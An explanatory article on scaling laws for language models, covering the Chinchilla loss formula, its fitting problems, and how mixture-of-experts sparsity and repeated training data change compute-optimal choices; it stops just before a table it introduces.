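# Scaling laws for sparse language models and for training on repeated data

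## How scaling laws predict a language model's loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how accurate a language model will be from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit these formulas to many small training runs and use them to plan large ones, since a developer can usually afford only one attempt at the largest size. The most widely used formula, the Chinchilla law from 2022, describes models that use all their parameters on every piece of text and train on each piece once. Many models no longer fit that description, because mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and developers who run short of good text train on the same text repeatedly.

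### Loss, parameters, tokens and FLOPs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one in twenty gives 3.0 nats, and certainty about the right token gives zero. A model's loss is the average over held-out text, which is text it was not trained on, and lower is better. A loss of 3.07 nats is what a model would get if it always narrowed the next token down to about 22 equally likely candidates. Some studies instead report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes of text, so that they can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

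Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training feeds the model text in batches and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The scale of a run is described by N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens.

The cost of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOPs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

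C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out the computation in attention (the layers that relate each token to earlier ones) that grows with context length. This computation is small for most of the models Kaplan's team studied.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the final loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

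E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by too little training, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms fall. Both are well below 1, so returns diminish. With α = 0.3, doubling N removes only about 19% of A/N^α.

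Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the five constants to 60 models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained in a single pass over 50 million to 6 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. The fit gave E = 1.838, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4964 and β = 0.4274.

Take a model with 250 million parameters and 1.6 billion new tokens. The size term is 216.58 divided by 250,000,000^0.2999, or 0.656. The data term is 4964 divided by 1,600,000,000^0.4274, or 0.578. Adding the floor of 1.838 gives a predicted loss of about 3.07 nats, at a cost of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Three variations show how the terms trade off:

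| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 1.6B | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.656 | 0.578 | 3.073 |
| 500M | 1.6B | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.533 | 0.578 | 2.950 |
| 250M | 3.2B | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.656 | 0.430 | 2.924 |
| 183M | 2.2B | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.721 | 0.506 | 3.065 |

For the 250M model, doubling the tokens lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters, and both take the same compute, so the model is slightly too large for its data.

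The constants are specific to one dataset and one training recipe. When Lovelace's team repeated the sweep on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered corpus, the floor dropped to 1.686 and the other constants changed. With the new constants, the predicted loss for the same 250M model with 1.6 billion tokens is about 2.75. A difference in loss between two studies can therefore come from the text rather than the models.

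### Splitting a compute budget

Most developers know their compute budget before they choose a model. With C fixed, a larger N forces a smaller D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone, which falls at first as the model grows and then rises as the tokens run short. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition at the bottom:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point a 1% larger model would gain exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens would lose. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

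N_opt = G · (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^b

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and quadrupling the compute budget should double both the optimal model size and the optimal number of training tokens. For the example's 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the formula gives 183 million parameters and 2.2 billion tokens, as shown in the last row of the table. The predicted loss is only 0.008 nats lower than the 250M model's. Loss changes little near the optimum, so a moderate mistake in the split raises it only slightly, but the exact optimum is hard to find by experiment.

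Kaplan's team had given quite different advice in 2020. Their fits gave N_opt ∝ C^0.73 and D_opt ∝ C^0.27, which meant that most of a growing budget should go into larger models. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and found exponents near one half. They then tested this result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style tests, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser. It was also the team's only test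 at that scale.

The two studies disagreed for reasons that could also affect any new scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of parameter updates over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all runs and read off losses partway through. A run scheduled to end at that earlier point would have reached a lower loss, so their data understated what short runs can achieve. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a similar account. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require a flaw in the training. Its simulation took the Chinchilla loss formula as true, left out embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) as Kaplan's team had done, and covered only models from about 800 parameters to 1.58 billion. It produced an exponent close to 0.73. On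 this account, both teams measured the same loss surface, but Kaplan's team measured a part of it where the local slope was misleading.

People now use the Chinchilla result mostly as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheap to run.

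### How researchers fit the law, and how well it fits

Researchers mainly use two methods to derive a scaling law from a set of small runs. The first uses runs at equal compute, often called IsoFLOP runs. Hoffmann's team picked nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, adjusting the number of tokens to keep 6ND the same. The loss at each budget falls and then rises as model size increases, and a fitted parabola locates the minimum. A straight line through these minima on logarithmic axes gives the exponents a and b.

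The second way fits all five constants at once to the final losses of every run. An optimizer searches for the values that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, usually with a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Lovelace's team started it from 324 different points.

Both methods have produced errors in prominent work. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a published plot, refitted the formula, and got β = 0.366 instead of the original 0.285. Hoffmann's search had stopped too early because of a scaling mistake in the code, which a lead author later confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implied about 20, which agrees with the original paper's other methods and with how the team actually trained Chinchilla.

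Unless α = β, the true loss curve is lopsided, so the parabola method places the optimum slightly off its real position. The error grows when the fit covers a wider range of model sizes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this bias even in noise-free simulated data. In the published data behind Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit. Because the loss curve is shallow near its minimum, this wasted only 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million.

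The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in measured losses that the formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect. Lovelace's fit has an R² of 0.998. The law generally does well within the range of the runs it was fitted to. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to two large grids of runs and found an average error of about 0.8% on held-out runs within each grid. The error rose to 2.5% on one grid and 5.2% on the other for models that were both larger and trained for longer than any in the fit.

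They attribute the problem to adding the size term and the data term. A sum implies that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how many tokens the model gets, but in the measured runs, scaling both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. This cut the far-extrapolation error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own grid but barely changed it on the grid from an earlier study. A bigger concern for planning is that the two formulas disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters, by a factor that reaches 100 at the compute budgets of the largest models, even though both have an R² above 0.99.

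A formula that fits losses well can still give a poor split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens, especially far outside the fitted range. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the formula for N_opt with Lovelace's constants gives about 270 billion parameters and 365 billion tokens. This is close to the split used for Gopher, which Chinchilla outperformed. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants to models of at most 1 billion parameters and do not claim that they hold at frontier scale.

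*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the two-variable formula has no theoretical basis and fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss. But when only model size or only data varied, power laws fitted the losses with squared errors more than ten times smaller than those of exponential curves. The remaining doubt is therefore about how the formula combines the two power laws.

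### The law's two assumptions

The Chinchilla law rests on two assumptions that held for the models it was fitted to. First, the model uses every parameter for every token, so N can measure both how much the model can store, which affects the loss, and how much computation each token takes, which affects C = 6ND. Second, every training token is new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes this explicit by defining D as the number of fresh tokens, each seen once.

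### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture of experts, or MoE, violates the first assumption. Most language models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which transform each token's internal representation separately. A dense model runs its whole feed-forward layer for every token. An MoE replaces that layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

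*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sets out the procedure used in current open models. A router, which is a small table of learned weights, multiplies the token's representation and produces one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores and ignores the rest. It turns the scores it kept into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their results. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes this as

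y = Σ g_i(h) · E_i(h), summed over the top k experts,

where h is the token's representation, E_i(h) the output of expert i and g_i(h) its weight. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k = 2. The first two go through. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's. The next token gets new scores and may go to different experts.

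A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two parameter counts, total and active. Suppose a small MoE has 20 million parameters in its attention layers and other shared parts, and 80 million spread evenly over eight experts per layer, two of which run for each token. Its total parameters, N_total, are 100 million. Its active parameters, N_act, are 20 million plus a quarter of 80 million, or 40 million. Its sparsity, the share left idle for a given token, is 75% counted in experts and 60% counted in parameters. Training on D tokens takes about 6 × N_act × D floating-point operations, the same as for a dense model with 40 million parameters. Real models are sparser. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and has 3.3 billion active parameters out of 30.5 billion.

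It is no longer clear whether the Chinchilla law should use a model's total or active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open models, describes a version with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20, and about 670 per active parameter. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of MoE design, applied the 20-token rule to active parameters instead. For a model like DeepSeek's, the amount of training data the rule recommends differs more than thirtyfold depending on which count is used.

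Developers adopted MoE because it lets them increase a model's capacity without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes it as the main way production systems do this, and gives the example of Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but only about 13 billion active. The design has become common. *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, a table in machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs, lists 94 MoE models up to December 2026, with between 2.9% and 20.8% of their parameters active. According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, nearly all the leading Chinese open models had moved to MoE within a year. The drawbacks are mostly operational. Graphics processors run best on large, regular matrix multiplications,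 but routing scatters tokens across memory, and developers have to keep a few popular experts from becoming a bottleneck. All the parameters, active or not, also have to be held in memory.

### Epochs and unique tokens

Repeating data violates the second assumption. An epoch is one full pass over a training dataset. If the dataset holds U unique tokens and training makes R passes over it, the model processes D = R × U training tokens. When R = 1, no data is repeated, and R − 1 is the number of extra epochs. Compute depends only on D, so training on 200 million unique tokens for eight epochs takes as much compute as training on 1.6 billion new ones. The Chinchilla law does not include U, so it predicts a loss of 3.07 nats for both.

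Developers repeat data because compute has grown faster than the supply of good text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) calculated that a compute-optimal model of 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than that. A filtered web corpus for Basque or Slovenian holds on the order of 100 million tokens. Lovelace and colleagues add that developers now discard much of the raw text they collect and reuse the best of the remainder, and that mathematics and code are scarcer still. Repetition is the simplest remedy and is ordinary practice in the rest of machine learning, but most early large language models trained for a single epoch. One exception was Meta's Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text, which went through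 its data 4.25 times and kept improving on held-out text throughout.

The third term of the law, B/D^β, becomes ambiguous once text repeats. Hoffmann's team explained it as the extra loss from stopping after a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. All of their runs covered less than one epoch, so every extra step also brought new text, and we cannot tell from their data how much of the improvement came from the steps and how much from the new text.

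## How the number and size of experts enter the scaling law

A scaling law for MoE models has to account for how much the idle parameters improve the model. It also has to account for the number and size of the experts, because 1,024 small experts and 64 large ones can have the same total number of parameters and need nearly the same compute to run. Several teams have fitted such laws since 2022. They agree that, at the sizes they tested, an MoE reaches a given loss with less compute than a dense model. They disagree about how much less, whether adding experts always helps, and whether experts can be too small.

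The studies use the same letters for different quantities. In a common notation, K is the number of experts that process each token, and the expansion rate E is the ratio of all experts to active ones. A layer with 64 experts and K = 1 has E = 64, as does one with 512 experts and K = 8. In both, the activation ratio A (the active share of the experts) is 1.6%, and the sparsity is 98.4%. The granularity G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Splitting every expert in two and sending each token to twice as many of them doubles G and K but leaves E, N_act and N_total unchanged.

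### Routing with a fixed number of tokens

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an early law in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). They trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens. They started from six dense designs with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and replaced every second feed-forward layer with 2 to 512 experts. Each expert was as large as the layer it replaced, and each token used only one, so N_act stayed the same regardless of the number of experts. They compared three ways of choosing the expert: a learned router that also spreads tokens evenly, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based on the token's ID number.

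For the dense models, the logarithm of the loss fell in a straight line as the logarithm of N_act rose. The simplest extension adds a second straight line for the number of experts. It fitted poorly, because experts helped small models more than large ones. With the learned router, the slope was −0.035 at 15 million parameters and −0.019 at 1.3 billion. Clark and colleagues therefore added a term that multiplies the two logarithms:

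log L = a·log N_act + b·log Ê + c·log N_act·log Ê + d

Here a, b, c and d are fitted constants, and Ê is an adjusted number of experts:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + m) + 1/E_max, where 1/m = 1/E_start − 1/E_max

The adjustment makes Ê equal to E_start with one expert and keeps it from exceeding E_max. For the learned router, the fit gave E_start = 1.8 and E_max = 314, so 64 experts count as 54 and 512 as only 195. The typical error on held-out models was 0.0058 in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 0.0080 for the two separate straight lines. Nearly all of the improvement came from the product term.

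The team also converted each MoE into an effective parameter count, which is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. With the published constants for the learned router, a model with 15 million active parameters and 64 experts performs like a dense model with about 94 million parameters, six times its active size. With 1.3 billion active parameters and the same number of experts, the equivalent is about 3.9 billion, only three times the active size. If the trend continues, the multiplier falls to one when b + c·log N_act = 0, and from that size up routing would give no advantage over a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Clark and colleagues estimate that this happens at 937 billion active parameters for the learned router and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two methods.

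That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation and is sensitive to small changes in the constants. Changing b by 0.01 would lower the cutoff for the reinforcement-learning router from 85 billion to 9 billion. The team did train one model of about 7 billion active parameters with that router and 64 experts, and it clearly beat a dense model of the same size.

The fixed number of tokens is a more basic problem. With 130 billion tokens, the smallest models saw about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest about 100. Larger models were therefore trained less thoroughly, and the effects of size and training cannot be separated in the constant c. At the predicted cutoff of 937 billion parameters, 130 billion tokens would be 0.14 per parameter, far below the Chinchilla rule's recommended 20 or so. In a side experiment, the 15-million-parameter design received four times as many tokens.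 Loss fell by 0.05 for the dense version and by 0.07 for the version with 512 experts. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and that the cutoff should rise with longer training.

### Letting the number of tokens vary

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, made D a variable and added granularity. They trained over 100 MoE models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. G ranged from 1 to 16, and E stayed at 64, so each token used about 2.3% of the parameters. Their law keeps the Chinchilla form and changes only the size term:

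L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N_total^α + b/D^β

They reached this form by elimination. The floor c depends on how predictable the text is, so it should not depend on the architecture. Longer training lowered the loss by nearly the same amount at every granularity, so the data term does not include G. The constant a remains because a small model should still have a higher loss than a large one, even with infinitely fine experts. The fit gave a = 18.1, α = 0.115, b = 30.8, β = 0.147, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58 and c = 0.47, with a typical error of 0.015 nats.

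For a model with one billion total parameters, these constants imply that raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss by about 0.16 nats. In the formula, making the experts even finer keeps lowering the loss, but by less and less, and by no more than about another 0.04 nats in total.

Smaller experts also need more compute, because there are more of them for the router to score. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the FLOPs per token in each layer as 72d² + 14dEG, where d is the width of the model. The first term covers attention and the active experts, and the second covers routing. With d = 4,096, E = 64 and G = 16, routing adds about 5%. With d = 256 and G = 64, routing uses about three times as many FLOPs as everything else. The best granularity, G, therefore rises with the compute budget, from 8 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 at 6 × 10²¹ and 64 at 6 × 10²⁴. When they timed one small model on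 a GPU, G = 8 reached a given loss fastest.

Their comparison with dense models reversed the 2022 conclusion. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best MoE matches a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and at 10²⁵ FLOPs the dense model needs more than 40 times the compute. They attributed the reversal to the data term, which falls faster for MoE models (exponent 0.147) than for dense ones (0.127). If D stays fixed while models grow, every model ends up badly undertrained, which hurts MoEs more, but if D grows with the budget, the MoE's advantage increases.

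The fitted constants support this account only weakly. The two data terms cross at about 1,300 tokens, so the MoE has the smaller one in any realistic run, and the formula has no practical stage at which dense models lead. The size of the claimed advantage is also uncertain, because the largest runs in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the figure for 10²⁵ FLOPs is an extrapolation by a factor of about 500,000.

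*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group's Ling team, gives more direct evidence on tokens. The team searched for the best split of a fixed budget between compute per token and number of tokens, both for dense models and for an MoE with 64 experts, four of them active, plus one shared expert that processes every token. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best split in their fits was 34 billion tokens for the MoE and 22 billion for the dense model, with about a third less compute per token for the MoE. Training both on the same number of tokens therefore tends to put the MoE further from its best split. Their FLOP counts cover only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, so they are roughly a third of the usual 6 × N_act × D.

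### When adding experts stops helping

Krajewski's team fixed E at 64, so their main law cannot answer how sparse a model should be. At Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the sparsity from 0 to 98% at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. They fitted

L = e + a/N_total^α + b/D^β + c/A^λ + d/(A^δ·N_total^γ)

where A is again the active share of the experts. The exponents δ and γ both came out at 0.16, so the last term is close to d/N_act^0.16. The formula thus has one term for everything the model stores, one for what it uses on each token, one for tokens and one for sparsity. The fitted λ is negative, which means that the sparsity term shrinks as the model becomes sparser.

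At every fixed compute budget, with no limit on total size, loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the highest sparsity tested. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but used fewer per token, which left compute for training on more tokens.

The result changes when N_total is fixed as well. Making the model sparser then leaves fewer active parameters for each token, and beyond some point the loss rises. The best sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger budgets. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives a best sparsity of about 87% with 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 62% with 10²¹, if N_act is taken as A × N_total. With the larger budget the model has already seen many tokens, so using more compute per token helps more than training on additional tokens. (One summary list in the paper gives the opposite trend for the budget, but the fitted surfaces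 and the appendix agree with the formula.) The sparsity values are less certain than the trends. In a separate fit by the same team, models below about 500 million parameters do best fully dense at most budgets, whereas the formula gives considerable sparsity for them.

The formula also extrapolates poorly to higher sparsity. It explained 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, which went up to 95% sparsity, but only 68% in the held-out runs at 98% sparsity. Many current models have between 95% and 98% sparsity.

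A Tencent team asked what happens when N_total and D are fixed and compute is free to vary. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and 10 to 50 billion tokens. Their law has five variables, including K and the share s of active experts that are shared:

L = ε + a/N_total^α + b/D^β + c/N_act^α + (eK + f/K + ms² + ns)·(1/N_total^α + k/N_act^α + h·N_act/N_total)

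The first four terms are a Chinchilla law with an extra term for active size. The first bracket describes how the designer divides the active experts, and the second sets how much that division matters at a given model size. The term h·N_act/N_total raises the predicted loss of models that activate a large share of their parameters. At a fixed total size, a larger N_act means fewer, wider experts, so the router has fewer combinations to choose from.

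The average error was 0.0059, compared with 0.0179 and 0.0152 for two earlier MoE laws that the team refitted to the same runs. The closer fit is unsurprising, since the formula has twelve fitted constants and Krajewski's law has seven, but the formula also predicted the loss of models with up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It predicts the lowest loss at 43% active parameters for a 20-billion-parameter model and 20% for a trillion-parameter one. Few developers would activate that many parameters, since each one adds compute. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculated the point beyond which an extra 1% of active parameters no longer lowers the loss by more than a chosen threshold, which gave 5% to 9%. DeepSeek-V4's largest model, with about 3% active parameters, is sparser than either recommendation.

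The answers differ mainly because the studies fixed different quantities:

| Study | Held fixed | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | N_act and D | Fell as experts were added, up to 512, with shrinking gains |
| Tian and colleagues | Compute per token and total compute | Fell as the active share dropped, down to 0.8% |
| Abnar and colleagues | Total compute | Fell with sparsity, up to 98% |
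| Abnar and colleagues | Total compute and N_total | Lowest at an intermediate sparsity |
| Zhao and colleagues | N_total and D | Lowest with 20% to 43% of parameters active |

Adding experts without reducing the active parameters lowered the loss in every study that tried it. When the total number of parameters is capped, there is an optimal level of sparsity, because more sparsity then means fewer active parameters. These laws measure resource use in FLOPs and leave out the memory needed to store parameters, which favours sparse designs.

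### Efficiency leverage

Predicting the loss itself ties a law to one dataset. Tian and colleagues instead modelled the ratio between the compute a dense model needs and the compute an MoE needs to reach the same loss. They call it efficiency leverage, or EL:

EL = C_dense / C_MoE at equal loss

An EL of 2 means the MoE needs half as much compute as the dense model. If both models train on the same tokens, EL is roughly the dense model's compute per token divided by the MoE's. Clark's ratio of effective to active parameters, which fell from six to three as models grew, is nearly the same quantity, measured at 130 billion tokens.

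The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Most comparisons started from a design with 64 experts, two of them active, plus a shared expert, and changed one feature at a time. These comparisons used budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The team first worked out how the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text used for each update) should change with the budget. MoE models did best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates, probably because each expert learns from only part of a batch. Each run used more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, to imitate how developers train in practice. That choice probably favours MoE models, which improve more slowly at first.

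Their law is

EL = Â^(a + d·log₁₀C + β·log₂(G/2) + γ·(log₂(G/2))²)

with a = 1.23, d = −0.076, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. Â uses the same saturating adjustment as the 2022 law and reduces to A + 0.016. The exponent is negative at the budgets that matter, so EL rises as A falls, and it rises faster at larger budgets. Because Â never drops below 0.016, the benefit of sparsity has a ceiling. The formula contains G/2 because Tian and colleagues define granularity with experts half as wide.

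At the best granularity, the formula gives these values:

| Active share of experts | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.0× | 2.6× | 3.6× |
| 3.1% | 2.9× | 4.6× | 7.2× |
| 0.8% | 3.6× | 6.3× | 11.2× |

The values in the last column extrapolate about thirtyfold beyond the runs used for the fit. The team fitted the constants only to designs with an EL below 6 and tested the formula on the more efficient designs, which it also predicted well.

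Other design choices mattered much less. A single shared expert was better than none or many. Replacing the first few MoE layers with dense ones barely changed the loss. Varying attention's share of the compute from 20% to 50% had little effect, though 30% to 40% worked best. Because the team varied these features separately, the law could miss interactions between them.

To test the prediction of more than 7× at 10²² FLOPs, they trained an MoE, Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The dense model's loss fell faster early on, but the final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the dense model used about seven times as many parameters per token. Under Krajewski's dense law, a gap of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to less than a 10% difference in compute, so the ratio holds up. This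 is the strongest single test among these studies because both models had the same developer and training data and the prediction came first, but it covers only one pair of models.

The same formula guided the Ling 2.0 models, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). They have 16 billion, 103 billion and one trillion total parameters, of which 1.4, 6.1 and 51 billion are active. All three use 256 experts per layer, with eight active and one shared, which makes A about 3.5%. The developers also report about 7× leverage, citing benchmarks on which the smallest model matches or beats dense models below 10 billion parameters and the middle one does the same against those below 40 billion. Those dense models came from other developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The formula gives about 11× for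 the trillion-parameter model, but its training budget, roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the developers' count, is nearly 7,000 times that of the largest runs used to fit the formula.

*Every Activation Boosted* also uses the laws to test design changes. For each proposed change, the team trains five models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters, with size, tokens and learning rate set by the fitted formulas, and compares the trend with a baseline. The paper reports that this predicts the final training loss to within 0.01 and takes 35% as much compute as the team's earlier method of training one larger model.

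Krajewski's estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOPs is far above the 4.6× in the table. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the definition of granularity, training settings and baseline sparsity. Sparsity explains little of the gap. Tian's baseline activated one routed expert in 32 and Krajewski's one in 64, and by Tian's formula this difference raises EL only from about 4 to about 5 at this budget. Training settings are a more plausible cause, because Krajewski's team used the same peak learning rate for all dense and MoE models, and an untuned dense baseline would make the MoE look better. Their estimate also relies on extrapolating a dense law fitted to models of at most 85 million parameters to models of several billion.

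Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Ling-mini-beta scored slightly higher than the dense model on average across benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0), but lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted performance on most tasks regardless of sparsity, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. The size of the dense model that an MoE matches can also depend on the test text. One MoE in the DeepMind study, with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, matched a dense model with 370 million parameters on the main validation text, 284 million on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 535 million on another text collection.

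### Whether experts can be too small

In Krajewski's formula the loss keeps falling as granularity increases, and only routing overhead makes very fine experts unattractive. Tian and colleagues found instead that, at equal compute, the loss falls and then rises as granularity increases. The minimum is at a granularity of about 12 by their definition, or 24 in the common notation, and it stayed there for budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum, at about seven active experts including shared ones. In their law, its position does not depend on model size or data.

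Much of the disagreement comes from the studies covering different ranges of G. In the common notation, Krajewski's runs went up to G = 16, while Tian's ran from 4 to 32. Krajewski's runs therefore stopped before the point where Tian's curve turns, and both studies found that finer experts helped in the range they share. Krajewski's team did see the loss get worse in a narrow model at G = 64, where the router had more parameters than the active experts, but they treated this as a special case and kept a formula that cannot reproduce it.

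The routers differed as well. Krajewski's team used a method in which each expert selects an equal number of tokens, so no expert is overloaded. Tian's team used the more common method, in which each token selects its experts and a penalty discourages uneven loads. They found that poor balance raised the loss and moved the best granularity towards larger experts. The optimum may therefore partly reflect current routing methods, and a better router might make smaller experts worthwhile.

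The number and size of experts matter little near the optimum. Tian's team used six routed experts and a shared one, which is close to Zhao's recommendation. At 10²² FLOPs and 3.1% activation, the formula gives this design 6.9× leverage, compared with 7.2× for twelve routed experts and 5.3× for two very coarse ones. Developers have mostly stayed in the range where leverage changes little. Zhao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B send each token to eight or nine experts, and the Ling 2.0 models use nine.

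## Mixture-of-experts models when memory or hardware is the limit

Experts that a token doesn't use add nothing to its FLOP count, so a FLOPs budget alone doesn't limit the number of experts. But every expert takes up memory, and a large MoE spreads its experts over many graphics processors (GPUs), which have to exchange tokens at every MoE layer. When the budget includes memory or GPU time, the best number of experts is finite, and under some budgets the best model is dense.

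### A law in which the number of experts varies

A developer choosing the number of experts under a memory limit needs one scaling law that covers both dense and MoE models. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted such a law to over 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each expert is as wide as a dense model's feed-forward layer and each token uses one expert, so E is the number of experts, which ranges from 1 (a dense model) to 32.

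They began by assuming that the Chinchilla form holds for any fixed E:

L = m/N_act^μ + n/D^ν + c

They then worked out how each constant should depend on E. The floor c stays the same for every E, as in Krajewski's law. For m and n they used powers of E, because Clark's team had found a power law in the number of experts. They let the exponents μ and ν vary with the logarithm of E, because earlier studies had found that experts help less as models grow and more as training gets longer. Finally, they replaced E with the saturating Ê from Clark's law. The fit gave c = 1.36 and

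m = 35.9 · Ê^−0.229 and μ = 0.189 − 0.0098 · ln Ê

n = 36.0 · Ê^0.553 and ν = 0.178 + 0.0259 · ln Ê

Going from 1 to 32 experts cuts m from 30.4 to 16.5, raises n from 54 to 235 and raises ν from 0.197 to 0.265. The lower m means the MoE gets more out of each active parameter, while the higher n and ν mean its data term starts higher and falls faster. The dense and 32-expert data terms are equal at about 2 billion tokens. Training on fewer tokens than that hurts the MoE more than the dense model, but beyond that point the MoE gains more from each extra token.

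More experts therefore call for fewer active parameters and more tokens. These are the compute-optimal designs at 10²¹ FLOPs, with the last three columns calculated from the fitted law and the team's parameter-counting formulas, at two bytes per parameter:

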